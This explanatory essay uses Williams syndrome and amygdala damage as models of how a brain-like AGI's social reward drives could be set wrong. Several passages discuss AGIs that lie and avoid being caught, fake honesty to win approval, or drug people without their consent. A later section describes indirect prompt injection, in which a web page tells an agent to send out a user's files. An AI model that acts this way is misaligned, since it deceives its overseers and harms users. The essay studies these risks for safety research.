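# Human clinical cases as models of faulty social drives in AGI

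## Social drives as a reward function, and how it could be set wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could learn and do most of what people can. One proposal for making an AGI care about people is to give it something like the inborn reactions that make people care about each other, such as discomfort at another person's pain and pleasure at another person's praise. A designer would write these into the AGI's reward function, the rule that turns what an agent perceives or thinks into a signal that strengthens or weakens its behaviour. A part of the reward function that responds to other people is called a social drive.

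Human social reactions vary from person to person, and some conditions and brain injuries change them considerably. Examples include Williams syndrome (a rare genetic condition), psychopathy, autism, narcissistic personality, and damage to the amygdala (a structure deep in the brain involved in emotional learning) or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (a region low in the front of the brain). Each is associated with a different change, and a designer can treat each as a template for one way a social drive might come out slightly wrong. The comparison is about machines and gives no reason to regard people with these conditions as defective or dangerous.

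The most detailed version of the proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. He writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical general AI that would learn the way he believes the brain does, by reinforcement during its lifetime, guided by a built-in reward function.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less blank and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs genetically specified circuits. It contains the inborn drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, so it acts as the reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this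 division and compares the Learning Subsystem to an untrained neural network that could learn almost anything, with the Steering Subsystem determining what it has to learn.

Social drives are hard to fit into this picture because everything a person knows about other people is in the learned part, as unlabelled patterns. Hearing that Xiu finds you attractive has a different emotional effect from hearing that Fang does, yet the brain represents both with much the same kinds of data. Genes also cannot specify a connection to a concept that the brain will form twenty years later. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and the preprint version of the paper (2026) presents the whole theory as an answer to it. A programmer could easily write the rule "subtract three points when a friend is sad", but would face the same problem, because nothing inside a trained network is labelled "friend"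 or "sad".

### From noticing a person to caring about one

Byrnes's proposed circuit starts with simple inborn detectors, which he supposes the brainstem has for human faces, gaits, voices and touch, much as it seems to have one for scuttling spiders. Detectors like these respond to rough shapes and patterns of motion, so they err in both directions. A spider detector, for example, will go off at a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. When a person detector goes off, it switches on what Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

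Small learning circuits then allow the flag to come on in more situations. Byrnes calls them short-term predictors and places most of them in the striatum and amygdala. Each one learns to predict when a particular steering signal is about to come on, using patterns of activity in the learned part of the brain. With enough practice, the prediction can switch the signal on by itself. This is why people get jittery when they hear there is a spider behind them, and why the flag can come on when someone merely thinks of an absent friend.

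The hardest step is giving the circuit an estimate of what the other person feels, in a form the hypothalamus can use. Another predictor has learned over a lifetime which conscious feelings go with actual pleasure or displeasure in one's own body. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, attention to one's own bodily sensations drops away for a fraction of a second, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment belongs to its picture of the other person, say a boss called Zoe who looks tense. The predictor processes that feeling as it would one's own. It also stops learning for that moment, so that Zoe's tension does not overwrite what it has learned about one's own body. If the flag is on and the predictor's output indicates displeasure, the combination signals to the steering part that somebody else seems to be suffering.

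This channel can carry only feelings, such as pleasure, pain and arousal, because the steering part already uses those signals. No inborn circuit uses a fact like "Zoe is looking at a saxophone", so Byrnes concludes that social instincts cannot respond directly to what other people see or believe.

Next, a friend-or-enemy setting determines whether another person's feelings produce reward or punishment. If the person is set as a friend, their apparent pleasure produces reward and their apparent suffering produces punishment. This reverses for an enemy, which gives rise to spite and schadenfreude. Byrnes leaves most of what changes the setting open. One of his guesses is that someone shifts toward "friend" when good things happen to you around them, such as when they hand you food while you are hungry.

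Physiological arousal, the brief jump in bodily alertness on noticing someone, then scales the result. Byrnes reads it as a measure of how much is at stake. For example, a neighbour and a boss may both be firmly on the friend side, but the boss's mood has a stronger effect.

In this scheme, thought alone can produce rewards, which is unusual in AI research on reinforcement learning. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why a brain would need this. If only the sight of a spider brought punishment, a person could close their eyes, feel better, and soon learn to do that every time. Because the predictors feed into the reward signal, believing that a spider is near keeps bringing punishment even when the person's eyes are closed. Similarly, someone who realises an hour late that a confusing remark was praise gets the reward at the moment of realising.

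All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is sure of the division into two subsystems, the inborn detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about his account of how feelings cross from the learned part, but describes the compassion circuit as speculative and "oversimplified at best". The animal evidence is thin. He cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints only if they were friendly with them, but concedes that a simpler mechanism, such as an inborn liking for happy squeaks, could produce the same behaviour. In the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025), he says the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science".

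### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes sorts the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | Other person's thoughts are elsewhere | Other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward rewards the agent when someone it counts as a friend seems to feel good, and punishes it when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward rewards the agent when such a friend seems to think well of it, and punishes it when they seem to think badly of it. Byrnes traces compassion mostly to Sympathy Reward, and pride, status-seeking and norm-following mostly to Approval Reward.

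Byrnes uses eye contact to explain how one circuit could produce both a desire for others to be happy and a desire for their admiration. Someone who looks you in the eye strongly activates your person detectors, and at that moment they are nearly always thinking about you, so the feelings the circuit picks up are largely feelings about you. How often this happens differs between people. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but does react to eye contact. Her circuit would be active mostly when others were paying attention to her, and she would grow up wanting admiration more than she wanted others to be happy. Byrnes says he has not checked the prediction this implies about people with low arousal.

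Two further drives are not part of this circuit. One is a simple inborn drive to think about people and be with them, which Byrnes discusses in *Social drives 2*. The other is wariness. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he sketches how a small child's fear of strangers might work. Inborn detectors register an adult, and the child responds with fear by default unless the learned part of the brain predicts safety. If a stranger plays with the child for an hour and nothing bad happens, the prediction gradually changes, and the child is not afraid on the next visit. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and does not insist that children's brains work this way.

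### A toy formula

The formula below makes it easier to ask what has changed in a given case. It is only an illustration and is not from Byrnes, who describes a set of interacting circuits without an equation.

social reward = company − wariness + sympathy + approval

sympathy = w_S × p × f × a × e

approval = w_A × p × f × a × m

Company is the reward for just being with people, and wariness is the fear of strangers. The weights w_S and w_A set how much sympathy and approval count. The other variables come from the circuit: p is 1 if the agent has registered a person and 0 if not, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, a is arousal, e is how the other person seems to feel, and m is how they seem to feel about the agent.

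If a friend is in pain, with w_S = 1, p = 1, f = 0.5, a = 2 and e = −3, sympathy is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 × (−3) = −3, a punishment that the agent can end by helping. Lowering only arousal, a, to 0.1 changes the result to −0.15. The agent still reads its friend's pain as well as before, but the pain hardly matters to it. Changing f to −0.5 in the original case gives +3, so the agent would enjoy seeing the pain.

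Because the terms multiply, different changes can produce the same number. With arousal back at 2, a weight w_S of 0.05 also gives −0.15, and nobody could distinguish the two agents by watching how they treat a friend in pain. The agents would still differ in how much they want approval, because arousal also scales that term and w_S does not.

The formula simplifies several things. Byrnes describes one circuit where the formula has two separate weights, and he thinks that crossing from friend to enemy changes behaviour in kind as well as in sign. The formula also leaves out learning. Reward shapes what an agent comes to want over months and years, so two agents with the same settings but different upbringings could end up quite different.

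### Putting the drives into a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes moved from explaining these drives to using them. He imagines a team that has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has a brain-like AGI running in the laboratory. The AGI pursues its reward with no concern for people and lies whenever that helps. The team asks him what reward function to write.

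He expects this starting point because reinforcement learning and planning are methods for finding whatever action best serves an objective. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) that these methods turn harmless-sounding aims into alarming ones, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says humans also learn by reinforcement, but evolution made most of them less ruthless by giving them social instincts.

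Current AI systems do not work this way, and nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes calls today's large language models "profoundly different" from the systems he has in mind, because they get most of their ability from imitating human writing. A commenter under that essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of these models' training. Byrnes maintained his view in a July 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. Whatever the proportion, this reinforcement learning does not run through a circuit like the one above, so a clinical template is of little direct use for understanding present-day chatbots.

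The 2026 proposal starts from human instincts but doesn't copy all of them. Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and drop the two enemy versions, perhaps by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so that it is always positive. But the circuit uses one's own emotions to interpret other people's, so an AGI that never felt spite might misread it in others. Byrnes would use ordinary trained classifiers for faces and speech to detect people. He leans toward having programmers ground the emotions by searching the trained network for its concepts of human feelings and labeling them by hand. Watching a lot of video could then support sympathy, while approval would need live conversation with people who judge what the AGI does.

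Byrnes says he expects even his favourite version of the plan to fail, and he prefers it because the others look worse to him. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motives need not be especially human in structure, so long as they produce safe behaviour in every situation where the AI could actually go rogue. Byrnes himself would be surprised if imitating biology turned out to be the best plan. It appeals to him partly because people already know a lot about how human motives fail.

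### Three ways it could go wrong

The *Notes* discuss three failures at length. The first concerns the moral circle, the set of beings that the AGI's sympathy covers. An AGI whose circle is too narrow would be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, while one whose circle is too wide might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

The circle can be narrow even when the detector works. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy fails to arise in people, and they map closely onto the toy formula. Someone may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may look at them without a gut sense that they are a person (both make p zero). Someone may also see the sufferer as an enemy (f) or as unimportant (a), or wrongly believe that the sufferer is doing fine (e). Sympathy Reward also gives an agent a motive to slip into each of these states. A friend's suffering is unpleasant,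 and looking away ends that feeling as surely as helping does, usually with less effort. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate.

Byrnes next worries that decent behaviour may depend on some chance of being caught, which he explores in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent system could make plans so secure that being found out would never seem plausible, and nothing would then hold it back.

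The optimist answers that Byrnes is protecting an image of himself as honest, rather than fearing exposure. He minds being caught in a lie even when the other person would not much care, and hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. *Social drives 2* argues that such feelings could outlast any real risk, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays anxious despite knowing that it cannot get out. But that argument covers only the short term. Over years without correction the feeling might fade, and the pessimist notes that people with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only in "a certain kind of setup".

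If an AGI learns by winning one person's approval, every rewarded episode includes that person expressing approval, whether or not the AGI was honest. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The two would look much alike during development.

The remaining failure comes from too much sympathy. An agent that wants only for people to feel pleasure has no reason to ask them first. Byrnes's example is an AI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward restrains this drive in people by making them care about norms and about what others say they want. The pessimist fears that a steady desire about the future will erode that restraint, perhaps by shifting the norms little by little until drugging everyone seems acceptable. The optimist replies that an AGI able to plan could notice the drift and object to it. Another argument is that very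 strong Sympathy Reward gives ruthless pleasure-maximising and very weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, so some range in between should do good without overriding everything else. In the toy formula, this depends on the size of w_S relative to w_A. The argument is a fair reason to think a workable setting exists but, as Byrnes accepts, it doesn't help anyone find it.

### Broken parts and dials

The *Notes* end with Byrnes's next project, which is to study human personality differences as products of inborn drives set at different strengths. Clinical cases belong to the same inquiry, but they involve larger differences and have a longer record of experiments.

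Psychologists who study these cases distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by what another person feels. Cognitive empathy overlaps with mental-state inference, or theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, intentions and knowledge to others. In the toy formula, cognitive empathy supplies the estimates e and m, while affective empathy is closer to the reward that results after the other terms are applied. Neither is quite the same as the split-second readout in Byrnes's circuit, which is involuntary and feeds envy and schadenfreude as readily as kindness. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes ordinary empathy as slower, often effortful, and leading one to actually share the other person's feeling.

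Evidence that two capacities are separate usually comes from a dissociation, a case in which one capacity changes while another, usually found with it, stays intact. A person who can tell that a friend is frightened but is not troubled by it shows a dissociation between cognitive and affective empathy. Some researchers dispute whether this means the brain has a separate component for each.

Even where the inference holds, there are two ways to interpret the change. One is that something in the person's brain does its job badly or not at all, though it works in most people. The words "deficit" and "impairment", which are common in the clinical literature, assume this interpretation. The other is that every part is present and working, but a trait that everyone has is unusually strong or weak. Byrnes prefers the second interpretation in many cases. His example is a dislike of frightening films,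 which nobody would call a deficit in enjoying them.

In a footnote to *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that the root cause of sociopathy is low physiological arousal. Since arousal multiplies the social rewards and leaves most other drives alone, low arousal would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval but not hunger. The toy calculation with a = 0.1 represents this case. Byrnes calls the explanation "a simple theory that I like", but it has not been tested directly.

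The dial reading, in which a drive is present but set to the wrong strength, fits badly where an injury has destroyed tissue. It fits better where a trait varies continuously across the population. A designer checking a reward function could find a missing term by reading the code, but if a multiplier is set to a twentieth of its proper value, the code is complete, and the designer would have to know the proper value to recognise the error.

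## Williams syndrome: friendliness toward strangers

People with Williams syndrome are best known for their friendliness, which often extends to strangers. In the toy formula, the syndrome might correspond to a high company term, a low wariness term, or both. An agent with these settings would enjoy people and seek them out, which is much of what a designer wants from a social drive, so it would seem to work well until someone tried to take advantage of it.

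### The condition

People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of 26 to 28 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* gives a prevalence of about 1 in 7,500 births. Most people with the syndrome have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, and they usually find language easier than visual and spatial tasks. Gillooly, Riby and colleagues (2022), in *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*, tested 21 children whose average age was nearly twelve. On average, the children had the vocabulary of a child aged six years and four months, and they scored about half of what would be expected for their age on a test of visual puzzles.

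People with Williams syndrome can have trouble with friendships despite being friendly. Eight of the 21 sets of parents told Gillooly and colleagues that their child had trouble keeping friends, and one described a daughter who would consider someone she had met five minutes earlier one of her best friends. Nine said their child found it hard to hold back and might, for example, hug a classmate and not let go. Other children welcomed a visiting friend with delight, then lost interest and went back to playing alone. Five parents, however, described strong, mutual friendships.

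Lough (2016), in *Social vulnerability in Williams syndrome*, had children walk toward an adult, or let the adult walk toward them, and stop at a comfortable distance. Children with Williams syndrome stood about as close to a stranger as to their own parent. They differed from other children their age only in how close they stood to the stranger.

Anxiety disorders are common in people with Williams syndrome, but social anxiety disorder appears to be rare. A meta-analysis, *Anxiety Disorders in Williams Syndrome Contrasted with Intellectual Disability*, estimated that 48% have at least one anxiety disorder, compared with 12% of children with intellectual disabilities of all kinds. Specific phobias were the most common, at 39%, and were most often of noise. Some of these fears of noise may be reasonable, since most people with the syndrome have unusually sensitive hearing and loud sounds can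 hurt them. The estimate for social anxiety disorder was only 1%.

This looks like a dissociation between fear of people and other fears, and it supports giving wariness its own term in the formula. But the 1% figure may be too low, because standard diagnostic criteria often rely on people describing their inner feelings, which many people with intellectual disabilities find hard. Six of the parents in Gillooly's study also described social anxiety in their children, including one who had to leave Christmas parties with a son in tears.

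People with Williams syndrome also vary widely, from extremely outgoing to withdrawn. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes* (Jenner, Richards and colleagues, 2023) reports that 30 to 35% score in the autism range on a standard observational assessment, although some of the behaviours behind those scores may be part of Williams syndrome itself rather than signs of autism. The template below therefore describes a group tendency and would fit many individuals badly.

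### Strangers at a summer camp

Most research on how people with Williams syndrome treat strangers relied on parents' questionnaires or ratings of photographs. In *Evaluation of a stranger safety training programme for adults with Williams syndrome*, Fisher (2014) observed their behavior directly. She recruited 21 people aged 16 to 48, with an average IQ of about 71, at a residential summer camp and arranged for strangers to try to lead them away.

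The strangers were 14 confederates, people working with the researchers. A confederate approached a participant who was alone, for example outside a dormitory or at a local restaurant, and invited them for a walk around the campus, offered to buy them an ice cream, or asked for help carrying something to a car. If the participant agreed, the confederate claimed to remember an appointment and left. A research assistant watched from a distance. This is an in situ test, which takes place in an ordinary setting without the person knowing they are being tested.

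Fisher scored each response from 0 to 4:

- 0: agreed to leave with the stranger
- 1: did not go, but did not say "no"
- 2: said "no" but did not walk away or tell anyone
- 3: said "no" and walked away
- 4: said "no", walked away and told a trusted adult

A score of 3 or more counted as a safe response. Before training, only three of the 21 participants ever scored that high. Two of those three had been tested twice, and both agreed to go with the stranger in the other test.

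Participants then trained for half an hour on each of three days. Trainers explained what a stranger might say, acted out good and bad responses, and had participants practise with feedback. The participants learned quickly. In role play, they averaged 92 to 99% of the steps correct, depending on the group and the day. They could also point out what a trainer had done wrong and what she should have done.

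Strangers approached the 21 participants again afterwards, and 13 met the criterion at least once. Three agreed to leave at least once, including one who had responded safely in both previous tests, even the one before training.

| Response | Before training (32 approaches) | After training (28 approaches) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed to go | 13 | 3 |
| Did not agree, but did not walk away | 16 | 10 |
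| Said "no" and walked away | 3 | 15 |

The role play tested what participants could do when asked (ability), and the encounters with strangers tested what they did unprompted (propensity). Training brought ability close to its maximum within a day, but propensity improved more slowly and unevenly. Neither age nor IQ predicted who would respond safely in this small sample, so the gap between ability and propensity is hard to explain as a failure to understand the lesson.

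At the start of training, many participants said they would find it hard to refuse a stranger because they did not want to seem rude or hurt the stranger's feelings. The trainers worked out polite refusals with them, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that", which eased this worry. Afterwards, participants often told several adults about the stranger, sometimes without having walked away. Fisher suggests they may have enjoyed the praise they got for reporting.

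The results before training are hard to interpret because the study has no comparison group of people without Williams syndrome. Many adults would help a stranger carry something to a car, or would politely decline a walk without moving the five steps away that Fisher's criterion required. Participants may also have been unsure who belonged to the camp.

The evidence that training helped is better. Half the participants waited while the others trained, and five of the 11 who waited agreed to leave on each of their two untrained tests, so meeting more strangers had not in itself made them more cautious. But the last tests came one to three days after training ended, and Fisher could not follow up with participants at home to see whether the effect lasted.

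### Whether the trust is blind

Perhaps the participants went with strangers because they believed that everyone means well, and some evidence supports this. Riby, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Stranger danger awareness in Williams syndrome*, used short videos to ask young people about encounters with strangers, and found that they had trouble judging whom to trust and often said they would join in the conversation. Studies using photographs have had mixed results. According to Fisher's review, people with Williams syndrome tend to rate happy faces as especially approachable, but some studies found the same for angry or sad faces and another did not.

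In *Abnormalities in early visual processes are linked to hypersociability*, Shore, Ng and colleagues (2017) showed 100 neutral faces to 20 adults with Williams syndrome and 21 without, and asked whether they would want to talk to each person. The adults with Williams syndrome were no more willing overall than the comparison group. They said "yes" more often to faces that other people had rated as trustworthy, but their "no" answers did not vary with those ratings. The comparison group showed the reverse pattern. This contrast is weak evidence because a direct test found no difference between the groups.

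People with Williams syndrome can also be quite suspicious. In *Reasoning About Trust Among Individuals With Williams Syndrome* (2015), 22 adults with the syndrome judged people who had lied to stay out of trouble and people who had lied to spare someone's feelings. They distrusted both groups and made little distinction between them. This attitude to lying is stricter than most people's and is hard to reconcile with blind trust.

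Self-reports complicate this further. Lough and Fisher (2016), in *Parent and Self-Report Ratings on the Perceived Levels of Social Vulnerability*, questioned 102 adults with the syndrome and their parents. Parents rated their son or daughter as more vulnerable than the adults rated themselves on everything except emotional abuse. In a study that Fisher describes, parents said their sons and daughters were very ready to approach strangers, but the sons and daughters did not rate unfamiliar faces as approachable. The behaviour at the summer camp gives some reason to believe the parents, though they might exaggerate out of worry.

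An experiment in Lough's thesis suggests that young people with Williams syndrome may recognise untrustworthy-looking faces but make little use of this when deciding whom to trust. Eighteen of them played a game in which they handed tokens to partners and hoped to get more back. They gave an average of 3.5 tokens to partners with trustworthy-looking faces and 3.0 to those with untrustworthy-looking faces, a difference too small to be reliable. Players of the same age without the syndrome gave 3.3 and 2.3. Yet when the players with Williams syndrome rated the faces afterwards, they clearly distinguished the two types, with averages of 5.3 and 3.1 out of 7. However, the game gave them little reason to act on this distinction, because every investment returned something.

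Friendliness also did not stop people with Williams syndrome from rejecting unfavourable offers. In *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024), participants could accept or reject divisions of sweets between themselves and a puppet. If they rejected a division, neither side got anything. The researchers expected the 14 participants with Williams syndrome to accept one sweet while the puppet got four, out of generosity, but they rejected these offers more often than equal ones. Typically developing children of about six, who had similar mental ages, did much the same. Both groups accepted offers that favoured themselves.

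In a second task, 17 people with Williams syndrome could share six sweets with an absent child, and at first they gave about as many as the comparison children. They gave more after watching an adult give away five of six sweets, and also after watching an adult give away only one, while the comparison children gave less in both cases. So the participants with Williams syndrome were not copying the amount. Foti and colleagues think that seeing an adult give anything was enough to encourage them. But the trial without an adult always came first, so some of the change may come from repeating the task, and the two groups did not reliably differ in the generous condition.

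These findings make it unlikely that the behaviour comes from a mistaken belief that everyone is good. Many people with Williams syndrome can recognise a liar, a suspicious face or an unfair offer. But when a pleasant stranger asks them for something face to face, they have other reasons to say yes, such as not wanting to be rude.

### A drive that makes an agent easy to exploit

Researchers have two main explanations for why people with Williams syndrome approach strangers. One is that they fear people less, perhaps because the amygdala responds less to signs of threat. The other is that they find social contact more rewarding. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* cites brain imaging that favours the first explanation, but few studies have tested how the reward system responds.

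The toy formula shows why low wariness is easy to confuse with a strong desire for company. Suppose an agent values company at 1, and its wariness is 2 with a stranger and 0 with a friend. Its reward is 1 − 2 = −1 with the stranger, so it keeps away, and 1 − 0 = 1 with the friend. If its wariness of the stranger falls to 0, its reward with the stranger rises to 1. If the value of company rises to 3 instead, its reward with the stranger is also 3 − 2 = 1, but its reward with the friend rises to 3. Both changes make the agent approach strangers, so only its behaviour toward friends tells them apart. Lough's distance experiment fits low wariness better, because the children differed from their peers only with strangers. However, a child who already stands close to a parent has little room to stand closer, so the experiment could have missed a stronger desire for company.

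Alternatively, the drive may be ordinary and something else may fail to hold it back. In *The neuropsychological basis of hypersociability in Williams and Down syndrome*, difficulty stopping an impulse best explained why people approached strangers. But *Amygdala and prefrontal cortex in Williams Syndrome hypersociability* compared 15 people with the syndrome to typically developing groups and found no such difficulty. If impulse control is the cause, the clinical case is little help in setting a reward function, because in a designed agent the fault would lie in how it chooses actions.

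The template is an agent with a high company term and little wariness. During development, nearly everyone it meets would be a colleague or tester with reasonable requests, so saying yes would usually be correct and the agent would seem warm and helpful. When asked what to do if a stranger wanted the laboratory's passwords, it could answer perfectly, as Fisher's participants did in role play. The fault would appear only when someone asked for something they should not have and the agent did not think the request was a test.

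One such test would not be enough. After training, Fisher's participants agreed to go in 3 of 28 approaches, or roughly one in ten. An agent that gave in to one improper request in ten would still pass five separate tests in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The participant who agreed to leave after two safe responses shows the same problem in a human.

Raising wariness might not solve the problem either. A participant who worries about seeming rude expects to lose the stranger's good opinion and to hurt their feelings. In the formula, these losses fall under Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. An agent could be properly wary of strangers and still give in if these terms were large enough. The polite refusals that Fisher's trainers taught suggest a partial remedy, since an agent loses less reward when its refusal offends nobody. This would help with a stranger who accepts a polite answer,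 but a determined manipulator could still act hurt.

Without the initial fear of strangers in Byrnes's sketch, the agent would have to learn caution from being betrayed. It might do so, but trust games with people who have brain lesions give some reason to doubt that this learning always happens.

### Instructions planted in text

Existing AI systems have a superficially similar weakness. Many companies now use language models as agents that read web pages and email, write code and take actions on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page that tells it to send the user's files to a particular address. If the agent obeys, the attack succeeds without the attacker interacting with the agent directly. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

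Estimates of how often prompt injection works depend heavily on the test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks with success rates above 60% and an evaluation of commercial coding agents with rates of 50 to 80%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5%. These rates are lower partly because the competition counted every failed attempt and required the model to both do something harmful and meet criteria for concealing it. However, the attackers had the advantage of seeing the full conversation.

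Even a low success rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt on a model had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 39%. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation of agents in working software environments, also concludes that moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents act on their own more often.

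In the competition, a model's safety depended more on its family and training than on its general ability. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and also found that greater capability did not by itself make models more resistant. Models rarely refused a planted instruction outright. Filters built to catch unsafe chat messages worked poorly on attacks hidden in an agent's surroundings. The best single defence was to strengthen the agent's own instructions against such attacks, although the effect on its ordinary work varied between models.

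These results support the practical lesson from the summer camp that general ability is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist exploitation. To find out, someone has to try to exploit it many times in realistic settings. The results also suggest that developers can improve resistance through training, as Fisher's trainers did.

Current language models, however, follow planted instructions because they can mistake a sentence in a web page for something the user wants, not because they wish for company. They learned to follow instructions, and they receive the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text. Fisher's participants often reported the stranger to an adult afterwards, so many of them clearly knew they had been talking to a stranger. Their agreement may also have depended on the company offered. In an online safety study in Lough's thesis, adults with Williams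 syndrome were more willing to meet an online friend in person than to take non-social risks, such as giving out a password. An attacker who plants an instruction offers no company and might well ask for a password. Teaching a model to distinguish its user's words from everything else it reads could prevent many of these attacks, but it would do little for a brain-like AGI that knew it was dealing with a stranger and wanted to please them anyway.

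## Amygdala damage: trust that does not learn from betrayal

Experiments suggest that people with amygdala damage can fail to learn caution from betrayal. This makes it useful to distinguish initial trust, which is how far someone trusts a person they have just met, from trust learning, which is how that trust changes with experience.

### Damage to part of the amygdala

Much of the evidence comes from people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic condition with fewer than 150 known cases worldwide, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?* People develop it when they inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from both parents. It affects the skin and vocal cords, often making the voice hoarse. Calcium can build up in the brain, mostly in the amygdala. The largest known group lives in Namaqualand, a region of South Africa. Nautilus' *How Your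 Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) traces the disease there to a brother and sister who emigrated from Cologne in the mid-1600s.

The effects depend on which part of the amygdala the calcium damages. In rats, the basolateral part helps the animal weigh the consequences of a choice, while the central-medial part produces fast reactions such as freezing. The basolateral part also restrains the central-medial part, so losing it alone can have different effects from losing both. Patient SM, whose amygdala had almost entirely calcified, showed very little fear. Jack van Honk, a neuroscientist at the University of Cape Town, and his colleagues expected the same of patients in South Africa but found heightened fear responses and a lot of anxiety. Brain scans later showed that these patients' damage was concentrated in the basolateral part.

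In Byrnes's scheme, the amygdala belongs to the part of the brain that learns. Damage there might therefore leave the inborn social drives in place but change how experience affects them.

### First impressions of strangers

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Iowa studied how complete damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain affects first impressions. They showed 100 photographs of strangers to three people with this damage, including SM. The three rated how much they would want to walk up to each stranger and start a conversation, and how much they would trust the stranger with all their money or their life.

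People with amygdala damage on both sides gave ordinary ratings to the 50 most appealing faces. They rated the other 50, which most people found unapproachable or untrustworthy, more favourably than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain did. Seven people with amygdala damage on only one side gave ordinary ratings.

All three patients could tell faces apart, and they judged people normally from written descriptions, so their difficulty seems to have been specific to recognizing warning signs in faces. This is a change in initial trust, and a test using photographs could not show whether the patients would have changed their minds about someone who cheated them. Two of them also had severe amnesia and damage well beyond the amygdala, which makes it less certain that the amygdala damage was the cause.

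### Giving more without expecting more

Researchers often measure trust with the trust game. One player, the investor, receives some money and chooses how much to send to another player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. For example, if an investor with 10 units sends 6, the trustee receives 18. The investor finishes with 13 if the trustee returns 9, but only 4 if the trustee returns nothing.

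In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2013), three people from the South African group played this game with strangers and invested nearly twice as much as healthy participants. Investors might do this because they trust the other player, like risk, or want the other player to have the money. The three did not expect higher returns or see people as more trustworthy, and they took no unusual risks in tasks without another player. The remaining explanations are generosity, or perhaps a failure to use their expectations when deciding how much to invest.

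### Fifty-two rounds with two partners

A single round shows only how an investor treats a stranger. To study learning, Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019) had five women with basolateral amygdala damage play 52 rounds, alternating at random between two partners (*The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*). Seventeen healthy people of similar age, IQ and background played the same game.

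Players received 10 units each round and had to invest at least one. For the first four rounds, both partners returned exactly what the player had invested. After that, the generous partner returned 100, 150 or 200% of the investment, and the selfish partner returned 100, 75 or 50%. The healthy players gradually invested more in the generous partner and less in the selfish one. The patients' investments in each partner stayed close to 5 units.

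| Average investment per round | Generous partner | Selfish partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Healthy players | 7.51 | 4.14 |
| Players with basolateral damage | 5.33 | 5.15 |

The patients overlooked good treatment as well as bad, and overlooking the good probably reduced their earnings more. If the three possible returns were equally likely, each unit invested would gain 0.5 units on average with the generous partner and lose 0.25 with the selfish one. Compared with the healthy players, the patients would then have missed out on about 1.1 units per round by investing too little in the generous partner, and lost about 0.25 by investing too much in the selfish one. These figures are approximate because the actual odds shifted slightly as players changed their investments.

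In the last two rounds, players rated how much they trusted each partner on a scale from 0 to 100. The patients gave the generous partner an average of 63 and the selfish partner 35. Healthy players gave 77 and 24, and the gap between the ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. But the ratings correlated with investments only among the healthy players. Some patients may have known which partner was better without using that knowledge. Rosenberger and colleagues urge caution here because the patients' ratings varied a lot.

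The young people with Williams syndrome in Lough's trust game also gave partners different ratings but invested similar amounts in them. However, they had only a partner's face to judge by, whereas Rosenberger's patients had dozens of rounds of experience.

### How much of the failure is social

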